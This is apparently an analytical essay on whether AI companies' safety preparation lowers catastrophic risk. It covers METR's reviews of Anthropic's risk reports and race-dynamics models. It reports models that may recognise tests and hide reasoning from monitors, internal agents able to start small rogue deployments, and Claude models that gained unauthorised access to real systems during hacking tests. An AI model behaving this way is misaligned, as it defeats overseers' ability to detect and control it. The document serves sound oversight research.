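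Other reviewers also rated Anthropic and OpenAI among the top companies. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how companies manage risk, gave Anthropic 35% in July 2025, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Its ranking differed from the institute's mainly in putting Meta ahead of Google DeepMind. Wang and colleagues, who scored companies on their promises to the White House, put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the top three.

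This agreement is weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be. All three ratings depend mostly on what companies publish, and the institute took its safety framework indicators from SaferAI, which also gave it evidence. The ratings are good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI disclose more and follow more recognised practices than most of their rivals. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be the best available alternative and still fall short of what the situation requires.

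### What experts wanted in 2023

A 2023 survey provides a standard that no rating organisation adjusted to fit the companies of 2026. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what AGI developers should do, and 51 responded. On average, respondents agreed with each of the 50 proposed practices. Ninety-eight percent agreed that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, have third parties audit models, restrict how people use them, and conduct red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

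The leading companies now do most of this routinely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind assess their models before release, test for dangerous capabilities and pay people who find certain flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI have also restricted access to their models' strongest hacking abilities. Meta has expanded its testing but is still behind. DeepSeek and Mistral gave the Index's reviewers little to assess.

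Independent audits are still uncommon. The Index's reviewers found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its own safety tests. More companies let outsiders test a model, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their testers. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", too late to protect against anything the model might have done inside the company during that period.

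The experts also supported pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Since then, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Companies have been much more willing to adopt practices that let them continue safely than one that might require them to stop, although OpenAI paused some of its training later in the year.

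Experts agreed in 2023 on which practices seemed sensible, but their agreement doesn't show that the practices work. A company could follow the five most popular ones and still misjudge a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. To judge whether companies carry out the practices well, reviewers need more information than companies publish.

### METR's first reviews of Anthropic

METR has had that kind of access several times. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of acting on misaligned aims in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts and answered its questions, and the exchange improved the final versions of both the report and METR's review.

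METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low. It found the evidence reasonably complete and the reasoning mostly clear. Part of Anthropic's case was that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so monitors reading that reasoning would notice if it planned sabotage. METR replied that Anthropic had not said precisely which tasks it meant. The model might not need to write out a simple thought, such as recognising that it is being tested.

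Even in the most favourable of these reviews, METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. METR considered this unlikely because of its experience with earlier models and because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found its reasoning weak in several places. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how reliably the company's alignment tests would detect a misaligned model, since the model might recognise that it was being tested.

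### A sound conclusion from weak evidence

METR's review in May was more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Besides the problems with the staff survey's sample and framing, METR found its answer options too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as a negative one, an error that matters more in a small survey. METR's objection to the overall argument was more serious. Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research and had missed the danger that AI might greatly accelerate AI research before then. This omission was serious because METR found exactly this kind of acceleration at Anthropic in the autumn.

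METR agreed with the original report's conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research independently in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating such a field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the original report.

Anthropic was therefore right about the risk, but partly because of evidence it had not presented. If a company would have reached the same reassuring conclusion from the same staff survey whether or not the model was dangerous, its method gives no protection against a later model that is dangerous.

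METR's own evidence was also getting weaker. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Anthropic's Mythos 5 before release, and the model did too well for METR to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task. But METR also had to rely on past trends and information from Anthropic, and said a more confident judgement would need more time and tests.

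### The August risk report

Anthropic's next risk report was far more thorough. According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it runs to 186 pages and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, and its most formal argument is in the misalignment section. Anthropic raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from very low to low, but noted that the evidence could still support the lower estimate.

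Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to cause harm covertly. Anthropic then argues that the faults it knows about should cause little harm, and that a model is very unlikely to have a severe hidden fault affecting its general behaviour. The last safeguards are monitoring and security, which Anthropic thinks are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such a fault does exist.

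Much therefore depends on the claim that the hidden fault is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately tried to train misaligned models, a review of how it trained the current ones, and its alignment tests. It says each of these shows that the fault is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely", as long as they don't all fail for the same reason.

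If two checks each miss a hidden fault 20% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if both miss it for the same reason, such as the model recognising that it is being tested, the second check adds nothing. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This would also affect its evidence from earlier models if it judged them by similar tests.

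Anthropic also included Claude's review of the argument. The review could help catch ordinary mistakes in a long document, but it is weak evidence of safety because a misaligned model would have reason to approve the argument.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz highlights two uncomfortable admissions in the company's report. Agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring on one occasion, and Anthropic's training put considerable grading pressure on its models' written reasoning, despite the danger that this teaches a model to hide bad behaviour. These disclosures are a reason to trust Anthropic's practices less, but they don't show that companies that disclose less have done better.

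METR's verdict appeared on 20 October in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from the July models was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

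Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Even so, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to believe its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reviewer who relied on the public version would probably have graded Anthropic too generously.

Two weeks later, METR also agreed that the July models posed little risk from automated research. The verdict hardly changed over about a year, but the case for it weakened.

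### Agents inside four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI.

METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would stop them).

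On means, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. Agents can now complete versions of this task that would take a person weeks. On motive, METR collected incidents of agents misbehaving and rated each by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it was.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They lacked the means to make one highly robust, so a company that seriously tried to find it and shut it down would probably have succeeded. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

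This result is more worrying than "low risk" suggests. In early 2026, these companies could not rely on their safeguards to prevent a small rogue deployment from starting, and the risk was judged low in large part because the agents could not sustain one. METR reviewed whole companies rather than particular models, so it could examine internal agents that no customer had used. A review tied to a product launch could easily have missed them.

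Later events confirmed that agents could act outside their limits unnoticed, though in tests rather than in rogue deployments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests, all built by the same partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

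Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed the fourth, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR had no power to order any of this, but preparing for its review led Anthropic to find the fourth case.

The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments about that model in March and May, months before Anthropic learned of the incident. Knowing about the incident might not have changed METR's conclusions, since the model had been misinformed about its situation. Still, neither Anthropic nor METR had all the relevant evidence when they judged the risk.

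### Can METR judge the companies that let it in?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that any authority it has there lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest if it were held to the rules for financial auditors.

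METR's account of the *Frontier Risk Report* supports part of this criticism. Companies could leave without anyone being told, at any point before they approved the use of their private information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected such decisions. But the companies had no right to approve the report itself, an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

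Anthropic had the right to veto the October 2026 review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even an unused veto can distort the public record, because reviewers may soften criticism in advance to avoid a dispute. In November, Anthropic did redact most of the evidence behind METR's main conclusions.

METR's friendships at the companies and its need for access would tempt it to be lenient, so readers have more reason to discount its agreement than its criticism. When METR calls a report far from adequate, the problem is probably real, but the same pressures could have made it too ready to accept that the overall risk was low. METR gave specific reasons for its verdicts, though, and critics who think the models were more dangerous can dispute those reasons without first settling how independent METR is.

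An entirely independent reviewer would still struggle to assess the risk, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Unlike a financial auditor, who can compare a company's accounts with agreed standards, METR has to help develop the standards while it does the audit.

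### What a low risk is evidence of

For a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe, it has to be capable of one, attempt it, and get past the company's safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that a model is capable enough and a 10% chance that it would try if it were. The risk is then 0.1% without safeguards and 0.05% with safeguards that stop half of all attempts. A reviewer would call the risk low in both cases, so readers would learn almost nothing from the verdict about whether the safeguards worked.

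Now suppose that the next model is much stronger, with a 50% chance of being capable enough, and that nothing else changes. The risk rises to 5% without safeguards and 2.5% with them. The company's preparations still halve the risk, but the remaining risk is fifty times as high as before.

METR's reason therefore matters more than its verdict. If the July models were safe mainly because they could not do enough harm, they would have been nearly as safe at a company with much weaker safeguards. Their low risk is poor evidence that Anthropic's preparations work, but it isn't evidence that they fail either, since safeguards may be effective without having had much to stop.

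A company could lower the risk by deliberately limiting how capable its models become, and that would count as preparation. But Anthropic delayed its next training run in November, so the delay cannot explain the limits of models it already had in July.

Evidence about misuse is better because some people do try to use AI to cause harm. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei writes that Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. A blocked attempt shows that a safeguard did something, which a year without a catastrophe can't show. But it doesn't show that the attempt would otherwise have succeeded, or how many others went unnoticed. There is also no obvious equivalent evidence about models that hide their aims.

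To better judge whether preparation lowers the risk from misalignment, reviewers could assume that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe and run their own version of Anthropic's tests with planted misaligned models, without warning the staff who run the safeguards. If a later model were clearly capable of causing a catastrophe, and METR still judged the risk low because Anthropic had passed such tests, that would be evidence that preparation had lowered the risk.

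## Can one company lower the risk while its rivals keep going?

A careful company can lower the total risk somewhat by making its own systems safer. It can do more by making safety easier for every company, or by giving its rivals a reason to slow down. Delaying a single training run does little to postpone dangerous AI while research continues. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone it by only two or three days.

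### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the simplest model of the problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

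A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds losing. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, so winning is worth about *s* − *D* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

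*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is above 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a level just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth nearly 0.3 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.25. When the leader chooses 0.4, both options are worth 0.2 to the follower.

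A narrower lead makes the race more dangerous. If *D* is only 0.05, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. This is worrying if the winner of the current race won't have much of a lead, which the AI Futures Project says is likely in *AI 2040*, its proposal for an international slowdown.

Adding teams also narrows the lead. If *e* is 0.5 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

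### What a careful team can do

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same *e*, but only the follower's matters in the two-team calculation. A leader's good intentions don't allow it to be any safer. A careful follower can make more difference, because if its *e* falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the leader in the example can be completely safe. OpenAI promises in its charter to be this kind of follower and stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, but such a promise helps only if the leader believes it.

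The leader could also take complete precautions and accept that it may lose. The follower would then need to give up less safety to win. In the example, it would win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be about 20% instead of 60%. This follows from the model's rules, although Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss it.

This partly answers Anthropic's argument for dropping its unconditional promise to pause, which was that if it paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the model, those developers do set the pace, but they are more careful than they would have been in a close race. However, the leader would find it hard to keep its word. Once the follower had settled on 0.8, the leader could win by lowering its safety very slightly. The follower would respond, and both would gradually lower their safety further.

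The calculation also assumes that the follower understands the danger and cares about avoiding a disaster as much as the leader does. A company that thought the risk was negligible would skip precautions even without a rival, and Anthropic's argument is much stronger when it is competing with such a company.

### Making safety cheaper

In the original model, a team gives up one unit of capability for each unit of safety. Better methods could reduce that loss. The paper does not cover this case, but its model can be extended to it. If *k* is the capability given up per unit of safety, and is the same for both teams, each team's score is *c* − *ks*. The follower now has to accept a safety level of *s* − *D*/*k* to overtake, and the same steps give *s* = *D*/(*ke*).

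With *k* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.4, as before. Halving *k* to 0.5 raises it to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%, even though the teams remain as close and as hostile. Preparation can therefore help even when it doesn't slow anyone down, by reducing what every team must give up to be safe.

The leader's safety depends on which company has the more efficient safety method. If only the follower has it, the leader's safety falls to about 0.27, because the follower can threaten to overtake at less risk to itself. If only the leader has it, the leader can be completely safe. Under the model's assumption that only the winner's AI can do harm, the leader should therefore keep its safety methods secret. In reality, several companies run highly capable models at the same time, so a leader that shares its methods also reduces the danger from the others.

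The model also assumes that teams choose their safety levels once, can't make agreements, and are slowed down by every precaution, which makes the race look worse than it may be. But it is too optimistic in assuming that each team knows exactly how safe its AI is. METR's reviews suggest that Anthropic does not know this about its own models.

### Amodei's race to the top

In his November essay, Amodei argues that precautions don't always hurt a company in the race. He accepts that commercial competition can push companies to cut corners, but argues that a careful company can use market forces to push them to be more careful. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes, its practices attract good staff, and its reports on risk help the public supervise the industry.

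Amodei's best evidence is about hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a particular responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it.

Amodei's claim is plausible, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But he doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that job candidates may praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate the practice's importance.

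Companies have sometimes taken safety measures after a rival took similar ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and in November OpenAI described a pilot with evaluators inside the company. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, but both companies also had the break-in at Hugging Face to worry about.

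The practices that have spread have slowed the companies only a little. There is much less evidence that one company's delay leads others to delay. OpenAI paused its training before Anthropic announced its delay, and did so because of its own incidents. Amodei's three-step plan in the September essay fits this record quite well. Anthropic could admit evaluators on its own, but he thought limits on the pace of progress would require coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually with authoritarian governments.

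### The case that a careful company makes things worse

Even a careful company adds competition. In the forum discussion *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, one commenter argued that Anthropic's presence puts some pressure on OpenAI to release products less carefully. The commenter also thought that Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic had probably brought powerful AI significantly closer, but that this mattered less now.

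That is one person's judgement, but economic theory gives it some support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, adding companies makes each one race harder, provided that the total danger at a given pace stays the same. The effect of founding Anthropic is less clear if its researchers would otherwise have strengthened an existing company, because that company might then have had a larger lead and more room to be careful.

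Amodei concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to start a "race to the top" on safety, and that it draws other companies into both races. He considers even the best current safety practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them is worth the faster race. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can lead by example from second place. Amodei says a company in second place has less influence, but he does not show that being in front adds enough influence to make up for the extra speed.

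In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, but they also took account of how their opponent had behaved. A careful company that pulls ahead might therefore encourage its rivals to take risks, but its visible caution might also encourage them to be careful. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger among executives with billions of dollars at stake.

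A careful company may also make dangerous work respectable. Amodei's evidence about hiring supports this objection too, because some people who joined Anthropic for its responsible practices might have refused to work for a careless developer. Investors and politicians may assume that AI can't be very dangerous if the people who warn about it are building it. But a warning is more credible when it could hurt the company's own business, and Anthropic's openness gave METR some of its best evidence that AI is speeding up research. Nobody has measured how these effects compare.

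Companies can also all stay in the race because each believes it is the responsible one. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the danger and continue anyway, perhaps because they see themselves as the lesser evil, though they can't all be right about that.

Finally, a company can use its safety gains to go faster. In the extended race model, when each unit of safety comes to require giving up less capability, the leader still gives up 0.4 of capability, so the whole gain goes into safety. It could instead keep its safety at 0.4. That would now require giving up only 0.2 of capability, and the leader could use the other 0.2 to move faster, but the chance of disaster would stay at 60%.

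Real safeguards often reduce risk and also help a company continue development. OpenAI's new monitoring made its research safer and also allowed it to restart its largest training run. Using a safeguard to continue useful work is fine, but if it brings a more dangerous model sooner, part of the safety benefit is lost.

### When rivals would slow down too

Gan calculates how much companies would gain by slowing down together during the takeoff period, which runs from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interests, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 4%. If only one company follows the slower rule, its rivals slow down somewhat, but the industry gets much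 less of the benefit.

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research. The comparison between one company and all of them is more informative than the exact numbers. Like the simpler race model, it suggests that one company's restraint can help, but Gan warns that rivals will not always slow down too, because their responses depend on how the prize works.

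Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. Whenever AI gets ahead of it, a disaster may occur that permanently ends both companies' profits. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high, they have reason to slow to a safe pace. In between, they may do either, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

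Companies that care only about profit will accept a lot of danger. In the simplest case, the danger is constant once AI gets ahead of safety research. Suppose that two equally advanced companies increase their profits by 20% a year if they race and 10% if they keep pace with safety research. They would both be better off slowing down only if racing carried more than about a 10% chance of disaster each year. Even then, one company might hope to gain by racing while the other slowed down. A company that also cared about the harm to everyone else would slow down at a much lower level of danger.

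Faster safety progress makes slowing down easier to sustain, because companies give up less speed by waiting for it. A company that publishes useful safety research may therefore affect how fast its rivals choose to go, as well as how safe they are. Convincing evidence of danger could also affect the speed of rivals that had underestimated it. But if the danger is low enough, companies may still race even when safety progress is very fast.

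The two models give conflicting results on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that information increases the danger. In the two-team example with random capabilities, the average chance of disaster is 67% when teams know each other's capabilities and 50% when they know nothing about anyone's, including their own. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

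The findings differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so information only shows the leader how close its rival is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can watch each other and respond. This is closer to how real companies develop AI, so Fudenberg and Koh's finding is probably the better guide.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. One company could do this alone, and its rivals would then have a reason to believe it if it said it was slowing down. Amodei's statement that Anthropic has delayed a training run is less useful to rivals, because they can't see what Anthropic is doing with its chips in the meantime.

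### How much time a voluntary delay buys

The day after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Lifland (2026) published the AI Futures Project's estimates of the delay's effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland also covered Anthropic's 14-day waiting period and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
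| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

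Lifland treats AI research as fully automated once AI is as good at it as the best human researchers. The later milestone is AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Delaying one training run does so little because Anthropic's researchers keep working. By January they will have had six more weeks to improve their methods, so they should be able to train a better model than they could have in November. They mainly lose the help the November model would have given them in the meantime.

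*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research computing power to the power of 0.45. Under this formula, a company that switched off a fifth of its research chips for six weeks but kept all its researchers working would slow by about 10% and lose about four days of progress. Anthropic may lose less, because it can use the chips reserved for pretraining to run other experiments.

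A waiting period has more effect because researchers must do without each new model until the period ends. The effect grows as AI does more of the research, which is probably why a 14-day period causes a two-week delay at the earlier milestone and a four-week delay at the later one. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a waiting period with a cap on the computing power used for capability research, since the cap would slow progress immediately. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year.

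The estimates are medians of very wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the one for the training delay is slightly too low. The figures for the 60- to 90-day period assume that it covers every small improvement, whereas Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown, which gives it some reason to welcome a finding that small measures do little.

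The figures for the 14-day period depend on Anthropic keeping the period in place throughout takeoff, but the company has adopted it only as an experiment. If its rivals don't adopt a similar period, they may reach the milestones first, and the world would then gain less than four weeks.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because he compares it with the gap between companies. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay to its next model would use up half of that lead. Customers buy finished models, so the company could lose a lot of sales. But if Lifland is right that the delay sets progress back by only two or three days, Anthropic's position in research will hardly change.

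Those two or three days also leave out the security and alignment work that was the main purpose of the delay, according to Lotz. If Anthropic succeeds at that work, the next model will be harder to steal and perhaps better behaved, whenever it arrives. The work Anthropic finishes before it starts training is therefore a better measure of the delay than how many days the delay slows progress.

In its August proposal, the AI Futures Project argued that slowing down is most valuable late in takeoff, when the danger is greater and AI can contribute more to safety research. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months. A six-week delay in late 2026 is probably too early to have the most effect, although Lifland sees some value in practising with the 14-day period now.

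### What the extra time could achieve

Amodei used to think there was little point in slowing down. He argues in the September essay that models in 2023 were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling dangerous AI. Current models have such faults, and researchers can study them.

The break-in at Hugging Face helped change Amodei's mind. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

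Anthropic's own measures would gain far less time than Amodei says alignment needs. Four weeks is about 8% of a year, and even the 60- to 90-day waiting period would gain less than six months. If he is right, Anthropic can't provide enough time alone.

Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too little, and that it would take many years to make the risk very small. The United States could not wait that long without an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American ones stopped. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) is less worried about losing the lead, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. This is a good argument that American companies can slow down without losing their lead, but a weaker one that they can stop for many years.

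Shorter delays are useful for work that people already know how to do. In August 2026, OpenAI needed about four weeks to expand its monitoring and prepare Astra's safeguards for release. Weeks are also enough to repair a faulty network control or test a filter. But researchers have been trying for years to find a reliable way to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, and a few more weeks are unlikely to be enough.

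Even in Gan's pessimistic scenario, delaying the whole industry by an extra month when it is near full speed lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 73%. By the same calculation, a delay of two or three days would lower it by about a fifth of a percentage point.

A company can get more from a delay by moving its research chips to safety work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes such a pause among six possible rules for slowing a frontier company. In Gan's scenario, the pause would raise safety's share of computing power from 5% to 55%. Safety research would have eleven times as many chips but progress only about 2.2 times as fast, because half of normal progress needs no dedicated computing power and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. These figures are assumptions, but it is reasonable to expect that chips alone can't replace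 good ideas and time.

A company could also do more safety research by taking computing power from its customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates the effect for a single company. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during takeoff, and the company does much of the extra safety work early enough to make later models safer. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous version of the scenario. The company's capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, so it doesn't fall behind technically, though it would probably lose some customers to its rivals.

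The effect is smaller when the company is only one of several. Suppose three companies contribute equally to the 75% risk and one of them reduces its share as much as this plan would. If the other two change nothing, the total falls only to about 69%. To get closer to 51%, the careful company would have to publish what it learned, and its rivals would have to use it.

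## Do outside rules and inspectors make preparation work better?

Outside rules and inspectors can make preparation work better, but hiring an inspector is not enough. American chemical companies that joined a self-regulation programme probably had fewer accidents as a result, because accidents already cost them money, but they do not seem to have polluted less. Nuclear operators accepted much tougher inspections, with a regulator ready to step in. California now requires AI companies to follow their own published safety plans, and New York will from January 2027, but neither state sets a level of safety that a model must reach. The federal government relies mainly on voluntary promises.

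### Fewer accidents but more pollution

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later, the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that was mandatory for its members. It contained more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress. A decade later, the association had still not expelled anyone for falling short. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI companies' safety frameworks have much the same design.

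Researchers can measure what the programme achieved, because American plants must report their toxic emissions and many chemical companies never joined. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, but this was a weak test because few companies joined or left during the period. They found no sign that membership helped, and warned that a programme like this can act as a "smoke screen" because careless members look the same as careful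 ones.

The programme's effect is hard to separate from the kind of company that joined it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure over a plant in New Jersey persuades a company to join, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, although nothing about that plant has changed. Comparing such plants with similar non-members gives a fairer estimate of the programme's effect, as long as cleaning up one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up the others.

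The results published in 2013 cover 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9%. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of that decline.

The same researchers found much more favourable results for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a fall of 69.3%. They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

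This estimate is less reliable than it appears. Members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year versus 1.12, according to the slides for a talk by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The benefit appears only after adjusting for the fact that members' plants were more dangerous to begin with, and it is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than usual. A simpler method, which matched member plants with similar non-member plants, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

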